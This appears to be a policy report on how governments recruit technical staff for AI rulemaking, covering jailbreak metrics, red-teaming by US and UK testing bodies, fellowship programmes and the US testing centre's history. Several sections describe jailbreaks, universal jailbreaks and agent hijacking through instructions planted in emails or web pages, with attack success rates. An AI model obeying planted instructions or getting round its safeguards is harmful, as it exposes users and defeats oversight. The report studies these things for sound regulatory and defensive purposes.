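# How governments bring technical staff into AI policymaking: fellowships, safety institutes, regulators' labs and expert panels

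## Why AI rules need technical staff, and the ways governments bring them in

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need people who can test AI models, interpret the results and judge whether a company's account of its product is accurate. Most people with those skills work for AI companies or universities. Between them, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore have tried four ways of bringing such people in. They host scientists and engineers as fellows for a fixed term, set up institutes that test AI models, build technical teams inside regulators, and convene panels of outside experts.

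Governments need technical staff as soon as they start drafting AI rules. Suppose a legislator drafts a rule that AI models must not be jailbroken. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack. Nobody could comply with this rule. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had jailbroken every system it had tested. Read literally, the rule would keep all of those systems off the market. Someone who tests models would see this at once, but a legislative office without a tester might hear it from the companies' lobbyists and then have to decide whether to believe them.

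### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Companies protect a model with several safeguards. They train it to refuse dangerous requests. They add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. They restrict the most sensitive functions to trusted users, and they monitor accounts for misuse, so someone who keeps attacking may lose access. Each safeguard misses some attacks, so companies rely on the combination. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models as barriers along the chain of steps needed to cause severe harm, so an attacker who completes one step still has to get past the next barrier.

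A classifier has to distinguish between requests that look alike. A question about a software flaw may come from the person who has to repair it or from someone who wants to break in. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also turns away more legitimate users. At the extreme, a model that refused every request would pass every jailbreak test and be useless. Any rule on jailbreaks affects this trade-off, whether or not its drafters notice.

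The margin also helps rank jailbreaks by severity. Some only unblock requests inside the margin, so the classifier has failed but the answer is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker can keep using it, and Anthropic considers this kind the most worrying.

A law that refers to "universal" jailbreaks needs a numerical threshold for the term. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, counts a jailbreak as universal in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. When UK AISI measures how long its own attacks take, it looks for a jailbreak that draws out answers nearly as accurate as those a similar model would give without safeguards. A technique that gets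 garbled answers to most requests could meet FAR.AI's definition but not UK AISI's.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A legislator who gives up on "never" will probably reach for a percentage. Suppose the rule requires safeguards to block 99% of jailbreak attempts, so that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that two in a row fail is 0.99 × 0.99. The chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

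1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once over 100 tries, and a more than 99% chance over 500. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 tries, it would have to block about 99.99% of attempts. Even then, an attacker who tried 10,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. It also reports an experiment that shows the effect without a jailbreak. The researchers put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small older model that anyone can download. In the main test, the model complied with none of them. The researchers then collected 100 answers to each request, at an ordinary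 setting for how much the model's answers vary. A second AI model, judging the answers, found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. Some of the 100 answers were incoherent or off the subject, so the exact share is uncertain, but one refusal was a poor guide to what the model would do when asked again.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. If one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but repeating any of the 99 gains the attacker nothing.

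The US government has measured a milder version of this. The Commerce Department runs a testing centre that began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Its staff studied hijacking, which is related to jailbreaking, for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. In hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) reads and follows them. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one try and 80% after 25. The second figure would have been practically 100% if every try had an equal and independent 57% chance of success, but some tasks resisted repeated attempts.

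Account bans also help the defender, since an attacker who sets off enough alarms may lose the account before the hundredth try. But attackers learn, and the fiftieth prompt can be much better than the first. In the same study, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against a newly upgraded model. After staff from the US centre and UK AISI red-teamed the model (attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses), their best new attack worked 81% of the time. The calculation no longer applies once somebody has a universal jailbreak, because the next request will usually succeed too, for that person and for anyone who gets a copy.

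A low rate of successful attacks also doesn't mean that a model is immune. For its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI helped to analyse more than 250,000 hijacking attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, although some were hijacked far less often than others. Regulators can use results from single attempts to rank those models, but not to determine whether a persistent attacker with a week to try would succeed.

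### What a rule could measure instead

Companies tend to compare a new model with their own previous one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't give legislators a minimum standard to write into a rule. They need a measure that works across companies, and there are three serious candidates.

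The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is the easiest to measure because a computer can run thousands of attempts and return one number. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number depends heavily on choices that readers don't see. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks with two different judges. A simple program that looked for phrases of refusal gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an AI model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, 31 merely restated the request in English. In another comparison, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after changes to the number of permitted responses and the way the search was organised.

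Other researchers have found more ways that attack success rates can mislead. Many attacks have adjustable settings, and a published rate often covers only one or a few of the possible combinations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that testers should report results across the whole range. Some models also answer harmful requests without any attack, so the method in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures each model with and without the attack to avoid counting existing failures as effects of the attack. A rule could fix all of these choices in an annex, but somebody competent would have to write it, and a company could still tune its model to whatever it contained.

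Expert hours, the time a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, come closer to measuring what a legislator cares about, which is how hard the safeguards are to break. UK AISI has used this measure on two systems released six months apart, and the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. But the result depends on who the attacker is. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, called time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". He also described a model that took his team around five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and around 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, so a single figure for the model would have been close to meaningless.

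The number of hours testers need also depends on their access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British testers had prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and a view of its safety monitors' reasoning. The company had also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Criminals have none of this access, so they would presumably need more hours. A company that gives testers generous access could therefore score worse than one that gives them little, which would be a perverse result for a rule to produce. The number of hours also doesn't measure whether the answers were useful. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or too hard for a novice to apply.

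FAR.AI uses an automated toolkit instead of an expert, and reports what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with it. This makes the test repeatable, and in July 2026 it showed large differences between four leading models. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 across every domain cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own test, but both results can be right. OpenAI chose its own set of attacks, and its figure appears to cover only the model's refusals, whereas FAR.AI tested safeguards that include filters and monitors. A legislator would form a quite different view of Sol depending on which result they saw. FAR.AI adds that its result is "not a certificate of safety" and that an attacker with real expertise could find far more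 ways around the safeguards.

The remaining candidate is the harm a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools. If a free scanner already finds a software flaw, a jailbroken model that finds the same flaw gives an attacker nothing new. Measuring severity became urgent in June 2026, when one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 although the industry had no agreed severity scale. Anthropic has since drafted one and illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

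Of the three measures, this one most closely reflects actual danger, but it is the hardest to use. The tester needs relevant specialists and up-to-date knowledge of what rival models and ordinary tools can do. The score can fall while the model stays the same, which makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak but is awkward for a release rule, since a company's duty would depend partly on what its competitors had released. The measure also gives little warning, because a safeguard may be failing while the model behind it is still too weak to add much harm, and the next model may be stronger.

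### What makes a rule workable

For a rule to work, whether binding or voluntary, a company must be able to tell in advance whether it complies, and someone else must be able to check. These two requirements conflict when the rule covers jailbreaks. If a regulator publishes the exact attacks it will use, companies can run the test beforehand, but they can also train their models against that list. The jump from 11% to 81% in the US hijacking tests suggests that passing a test on old attacks may mean little. If the regulator keeps the attacks secret, the test stays hard to game, but a company learns whether it complied only after it has built the product.

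One option is to require models to withstand known classes of attack. FAR.AI has published a minimal standard of this kind. It relies only on defences that other developers already use, so a failure is hard to excuse. Companies can test themselves against the standard, though passing doesn't show how a model would handle a new attack.

A rule can also require companies to take specific steps instead of achieving a score. A company might have to test before release, admit outside testers, report serious jailbreaks and fix them by a deadline. Inspectors can check these steps from records. But a company could do all this and still release a model with poor safeguards, unless someone can judge the quality of the testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it takes an engineer to judge whether that is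 a lot or a little for such a model.

The legislator's sentence might end up requiring that, before release, outside testers spend 40 hours looking for a jailbreak that unlocks three quarters of a fixed set of cyberattack requests, and that the company fix whatever they find. These numbers are invented, and setting the real ones would be a technical decision, as would choosing the testers' level of access, the judge and the contents of the set. A company could rehearse the test with its own staff, and a regulator could repeat it. This rule is far better than "models must not be jailbroken", and no legislative office could write it without technical help.

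### Four ways to employ the people

The four designs differ in who employs the technical staff, how long they stay, what access they have to models and what legal power backs their work. The table gives the typical case for each.

| Design | Employer | Length of stay | Access to models | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fellowship | Often an outside body, which pays the fellow to work in a government or legislative office | A fixed term | What the public can use, plus whatever the host office can obtain | None of the fellow's own; the fellow advises people who have it |
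| AI safety institute | The government | Longer than a fellowship, on government contracts | Often early and deep, by agreement with companies | Usually none |
| Technical team inside a regulator | The regulator | As long as the regulator can keep them | What the law entitles the regulator to demand | Investigations, orders and penalties |
| Expert panel | Universities, research groups or firms; members usually keep their jobs | Part-time, for a set mandate | Mostly through the body the panel advises | Advice, sometimes with a formal right to raise an alarm |

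Technical fellows work closest to the drafting of legislation. A fellow may be in the room when a legislator proposes a requirement that is impossible to meet, and can object before the text is public. But fellows usually have no laboratory, and they leave when their terms end.

An institute can do the testing itself. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes staff from leading companies and universities who specialise in machine learning, cybersecurity, biology or social science. The institute hopes to inform officials in the UK and abroad, turn its findings into shared standards, and help companies fix their models, all of which depend on persuasion. OpenAI gave the British testers access under a voluntary agreement, so they saw more than most regulators could have asked for, but a company is free to withdraw such access.

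A regulator's engineers may be able to demand documents or access that a company would rather withhold, and their findings can lead to a fine. To use those powers, the regulator has to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. Its evidence also has to survive a legal challenge, and evidence based on the rougher measures of jailbreak resistance might not.

Expert panels let governments draw on people who would never take a government job, though these experts work for the panel only part-time. Most panels can only advise. The EU's Scientific Panel can also send a qualified alert, a formal warning about a systemic risk, to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models.

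Governments combine these designs. An institute may host fellows, and a regulator may rely on an institute's tests or a panel's advice. Having someone who can do each part of the work matters more than what the bodies are called.

### Five questions for any design

A finding about jailbreaks has to pass through several people before it changes what companies do, and it can stall with any of them. Asking five questions shows where it stalled.

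1. **Did the body find or confirm the fact?** Its staff, or testers working with them, should have attacked the safeguards or examined the evidence closely. Repeating a company's summary is not enough.
2. **Did it turn the fact into a shared measure?** Others have to be able to use the measure and get comparable results. Hours counted by one team in its own way are a start.
3. **Did a rule adopt the measure?** The rule may be a law, a code of practice, a condition in a government contract or a voluntary standard. A reference to "robust" safeguards does not settle what a company has to show.
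4. **Can anyone enforce the rule?** Someone needs the authority to obtain the evidence, the skill to read it, and a consequence to impose when a company falls short.
5. **Did anyone revise the rule when the facts changed?** A mark of 60% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests would have narrowly failed GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra would have cleared it by more than 30 points.

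## Technical fellows in the US Congress, US agencies and the UK government

Congress relies on technical fellows because it employs few technical staff of its own. Travis Moore faced this shortage as legislative director for Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, when he had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Bordelon (2023) reports in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that nobody in Congress could answer Moore's questions, so he took them to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, a non-profit that has placed technologists in congressional offices every year since 2016.

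### The technical staff Congress gave up

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office overseen by a board with equal numbers from each party. Its staff wrote about 750 studies on subjects including missile defence and genetic engineering, setting out options for legislators without recommending one. Republicans, led in the House by Newt Gingrich, won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and stopped funding the office in 1995. Its critics said that it was slow and that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere.

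Moore blames the closure for much of today's shortage, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the office. Permanent staff could remember why the last bill failed, and they wouldn't depend on an outside donor for their salaries. But the old complaint about speed would matter for AI, and a rebuilt office would have to answer some questions within days. The original office's major studies often took more than a year, and UK AISI's timings show how much safeguards can change between systems released six months apart.

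The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, whose specialists write technology assessments, audit federal research programmes and advise committees. The office published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. Auditors can use it to question agencies about testing and monitoring, but it doesn't give legislators a standard for how well a frontier model must resist jailbreaks.

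According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), no member of the House appeared in October 2026 to employ anyone in their own office to work solely on AI. Representative Moran, a Republican, was about to recruit the first such staffer and advertised the post as a fellowship.

### How a fellowship works

Three programmes supply many of Washington's technical fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest, the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships, which began with seven fellows in 1973, according to STPF Alumni's *Who We Are*. TechCongress places fellows mainly in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, started placing fellows in 2022 and specialises in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It also sends people to federal agencies and think tanks.

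Horizon selects fellows using written answers, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to the call for its 2027 cohort in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It doesn't require policy experience. AAAS takes scientists with doctorates and highly experienced engineers with master's degrees. Some of its partner societies, such as the American Geophysical Union (AGU), choose and support their own congressional fellows, as AGU's *Review Process* explains.

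An outside body usually pays the fellow's salary, so the host office gets a specialist without drawing on its own staff budget. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover the salaries of people working in Congress or the federal government, as Politico noted in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

Fellows and offices choose each other. Horizon gives its fellows part-time training from January to March on how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May the fellows approach offices that interest them, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. TechCongress also helps its fellows choose an office.

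A congressional fellow does much the same work as other staff. *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, from TechCongress, lists research, briefing members, preparing hearings and writing legislation, all under a senior staff member. The office decides what the fellow works on and what to do with the advice. For example, a fellow can tell a senator that nobody could comply with a clause banning all jailbreaks, but the senator may still keep the clause.

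| Programme | Size | Term | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 15 fellows in 2026 | January to October for early-career fellows; January to December for senior fellows | $6,500 a month for early-career fellows in 2027; $96,720 a year for senior fellows in 2026 |
| AAAS | More than 250 fellows a year across the federal government | One year | Differs between sponsors; the American Physical Society offered $88,992 for 2026–27 |
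| Horizon | 35 fellows in 2026 | Six months for junior fellows; 12 months for others, who may get a second term | Base salaries for 2027 of $78,000 (junior), $130,000 (fellow) and at least $190,000 (senior) |

TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* gives the senior TechCongress stipend, Illinois Physics' *Now Open* gives the physicists' figure, and a Horizon Institute for Public Service job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, gives the size of Horizon's cohort. Horizon's pay has risen quickly. In 2023 most of its fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

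When the term ends, the office loses the fellow unless it can find the money to hire them. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government work. The figures are compatible because someone who leaves a Senate office for a think tank counts as a loss in the TechCongress figure but can count as a success in Horizon's. Retention in Congress matters more to a senator who needs to revise an AI bill two years later.

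A congressional office can come to depend on a succession of fellows. For example, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator active on AI, had one fellow from Horizon and another from AAAS in 2023. In 2026 he had one from TechCongress, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Nine of that year's 15 TechCongress fellows had AI among their listed subjects, including its effects on energy, work and national security, but none had the testing of models or their safeguards as a subject.

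### Two texts with named fellows behind them

Legislation seldom shows who wrote which line. Stanford University's Tech Ethics and Policy Fellowship, which sends students to Washington for ten weeks in the summer, has published unusually specific accounts of its fellows' work. These accounts make it possible to trace what happened to two texts that fellows worked on.

Liana Keesing, an electrical engineering student, joined the staff of the Senate's homeland security committee as a fellow in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023), she proposed a hearing on how the government buys AI on her first day, and the committee agreed. She stayed on to help outline a bill based on what the committee learned. The next summer another fellow, Allison Jia, worked on the resulting bill, the PREPARED for AI Act. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) reports that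 Jia researched definitions she thought were wrong and gave her evidence to the team, which changed the text in response.

The bill would have made federal agencies assess the risks of AI systems before buying or using them, and test and monitor the riskier ones. It did not specify how well a model's safeguards must resist jailbreaks. The committee approved the bill in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

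Avi Gupta, a computer science student, spent the summer of 2023 at the White House budget office, drafting guidance on how agencies should manage AI risks. When generative AI became a priority for the administration, his small team helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. Among other things, the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government, though it set no score they had to reach. It remained in force until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

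More of the guidance has survived. The final version, from March 2024, required agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but kept a requirement to test "high-impact" systems before use. These tests mainly check whether a system works properly in the job the agency gives it, not whether a determined attacker can break its safeguards.

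It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened without the fellows. Jia's team consulted more than 100 outside groups and agencies, any of which might have objected to the same definitions. Her manager praised the programme but did not point to a particular clause. Gupta's role in the executive order is known only in outline, and nothing connects him with its section on red-teaming. Keesing's hearing is the strongest case, because she proposed it and the committee then held it, but the committee already held regular AI hearings and might have reached the subject anyway.

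Nearly all the evidence for fellowships comes from the programmes themselves, which need applicants and donors, and it mostly counts placements and careers. TechCongress (2025) credits that year's fellows with supporting legislation on generative AI, age verification and cybersecurity, but "supporting" could mean drafting the central clause or booking the witnesses. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, relies partly on every fellow who had finished by then having stayed in policy or public service, but many of them may have already planned such careers. A better test would compare bills from offices that got a fellow with bills from offices that wanted one and didn't get one, and have outside engineers judge the technical clauses without knowing which offices had fellows.

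### A stopgap in the agencies

Biden's executive order gave federal agencies a great deal of technical work, but they had few people to do it. In 2024 TechCongress offered to place technologists with them through a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, its first programme in the executive branch. Applicants needed at least seven years' experience or postgraduate study, and fellows would serve for 12 months on a stipend of $190,000 a year. Possible hosts included the departments of Energy, State, Homeland Security and Commerce, which houses the US centre.

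These fellows would have worked more directly with the models than most of their counterparts in Congress. The duties TechCongress listed included researching red-teaming and model assessments, advising on the automated evaluations that other engineers were building, and helping with technical guidelines. In principle, the fellows could have helped turn a test finding about jailbreaks into a shared measure.

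TechCongress called the scheme a stopgap and promised not to repeat it. The agencies would get a "time-bound proof of concept" for employing AI safety staff, and might then create their own posts. This had worked before, when TechCongress placed fellows in Congress in 2020 to help it move its work online and the House later set up and funded a permanent digital service.

The outcome is much less clear this time. The fellows were due to start in August or September 2024, so they would have been less than halfway through their year when Trump revoked the order they had come to carry out. There is no good public evidence that any agency created a permanent post because of the fellowship. The shortage of specialists outlasted it. In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship and gave the government's lack of AI and cybersecurity specialists as the reason, according to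 *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). It wanted people who could start work in executive branch offices as soon as possible, and offered salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, or from $250,000 for senior fellows.

### The dispute over outside money

An office that can't afford its own expert has to accept one paid by somebody else, and that funder may care how the law turns out. The argument about this became public in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had funded Horizon's first cohort with nearly $3 million. The grant-maker's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.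 Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause human extinction. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and towards a licensing system that only the largest companies could cope with. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

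Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and didn't steer them to particular offices. He added in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to influence specific policies. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document that Politico had found somewhat weakens his claim about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that applicants needn't hold any particular worldview.

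Two months later Bordelon reported that AI companies were also paying for fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money for six AI specialists whom AAAS placed in Senate offices that autumn. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. AAAS said the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they were placed. Rounds and Martin Heinrich, two of the senators leading the work on AI legislation, each had a fellow from this group as well as one from Horizon.

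TechCongress has gone furthest to avoid the problem. It started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations. Moore also saw an applicant's wish to work only on AI as a warning sign. That protects Congress from single-issue advocates, but it may also turn away someone who has spent three years breaking AI safeguards and wants to continue only that work.

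Most people who will pay for an AI specialist in Congress do so because they care about AI policy, so a strict ban like Stretton's would remove many of the fellows along with the conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. An office could do this immediately, and it would at least let a reader of a bill ask whether a fellow's funder had influenced it.

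Since then the criticism has spread to the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls, a cause many effective altruists support. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would give American buyers priority for advanced chips and did not concern model testing. Banks's office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped write it. The Senate put the measure into its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

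Horizon answered that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that host offices direct the work. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. That makes a partisan plot unlikely, but the fellows may still share a view of AI risk that cuts across party lines. Nobody outside these offices can see what a fellow wrote, so it is equally hard for critics to prove capture and for the programmes to prove benefit.

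Even so, the association with effective altruism has become more of a political liability. By September 2026, senior Trump administration officials, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, had publicly attacked effective altruism, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The attacks weren't aimed at fellowships. But Horizon had spent that summer recruiting people to work in the administration's offices, and a fellow whose salary can be traced to an effective altruist donor may now find it harder to get officials there to listen.

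### British fellows who build tools, and officials who study

Two British fellowship schemes involve quite different jobs. In one, the Open-Source AI Fellowship, fellows spend 12 months writing software in the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds tools for civil servants. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave $1 million for the scheme to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. The UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* (2025) suggested projects such as translation for national security work and faster planning decisions.

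The first fellows, announced in January 2026, included Armin Mustafa of the University of Surrey and Angus Williams of the Turing Institute (Horton, 2026, *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships*). Some projects use images and video to help councils decide what to repair first, and others run AI on secure networks or offline.

Meta's interest here is easier to see than a donor's interest in a Senate office. The government named Meta's Llama models as an example of what the fellows would use, so the company may gain a customer, or at least get officials used to its models. The work could also teach officials about safeguards. When a department runs a model offline, the developer can't watch for misuse or close an attacker's account, so the department has to provide those protections itself. But the fellows' job is to deliver working tools, and any lesson for regulation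 would be a by-product.

Imperial College London's scheme instead teaches people who already work for the government. Twenty senior civil servants took part in 2025, according to Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice*. Over nine months they attended four in-person sessions and worked with academic mentors on questions such as whether AI that explains its decisions could suit safety-critical uses. Government evaluators taught them to record how a service performs before adding AI to it, and to use randomised trials where they can. These are sound ways to find out whether a tool saves time, but they won't show whether someone can jailbreak it.

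Imperial College London lists 23 fellows for 2026, including Gabi Commatteo, who leads AI regulation at the medicines regulator, and Andy Corcoran, who heads national security partnerships at UK AISI. Georgetown University in Washington has a similar scheme for congressional staff. The Imperial fellows don't need a new job when the course ends, which avoids the worst problem of the American placements. Commatteo may still be at her agency when it has to revise a rule. She should then be better able to question a company's test results, but she would still need someone else to test the model by attacking it.

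## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

A small centre in the Commerce Department does much of the US government's work of attacking AI models to test them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. The centre has had three names since 2023, and Congress has never passed a law establishing it.

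### Three names and no statute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. She wanted it to develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test emerging risks. Its legal basis was Biden's order and NIST's general authority to study AI and help develop standards, so a later Commerce Secretary could reorganise or close it without asking Congress.

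In June 2025, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the government's AI testing centre as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the administration then directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

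The centre's third name had more to do with a change in vocabulary. Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

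NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks and helps write guidelines. Its evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also has to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The same small staff that measures the weaknesses of American products must also defend their makers' interests abroad, by opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards.

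| Name | Legal basis | Main work | Yearly budget | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, from November 2023 | Biden's executive order, until Trump revoked it in January 2025; NIST's general authority | Testing and guidance on the safety of advanced models | About $10 million | New body |
| CAISI, from June 2025 | Lutnick's decision; NIST's general authority | Voluntary testing for national security risks; evaluations of Chinese models | $10 million or $15 million, depending on the source | "Safety" left the name and authenticating AI content left the stated tasks; work on rival systems and foreign regulation came in |
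| CAISSI, from autumn 2026 | As before | As before | About $10 million | A new name |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million, perhaps because it counts money from other sources. IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year, roughly what UK AISI gets, to carry out all its AI readiness tasks under the AI Action Plan.

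### How the centre gets to test models

The centre can't order a company to hand over a model, so it depends on agreements, and a company that dislikes its test results can stop cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release.

These agreements led to joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the centre and UK AISI published in November 2024. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and in most cases got past the model's built-in safeguards. The result gave officials who read it good reason to doubt a rule banning all jailbreaks.

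The centre reports some findings directly to companies, which then fix the problems. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said an attack that combined the flaws with hijacking succeeded about half the time. No law required the company to fix them, but it said it did so within one business day.

Agreements can also give the centre versions of a model that the public never sees. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre's staff measured the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for a lack of skill.

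The centre can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model. This partly explains why the centre's most detailed public reports are about Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention that January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Staff used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public. The centre had built others with universities and federal agencies, and these were private, so developers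 couldn't easily train on them.

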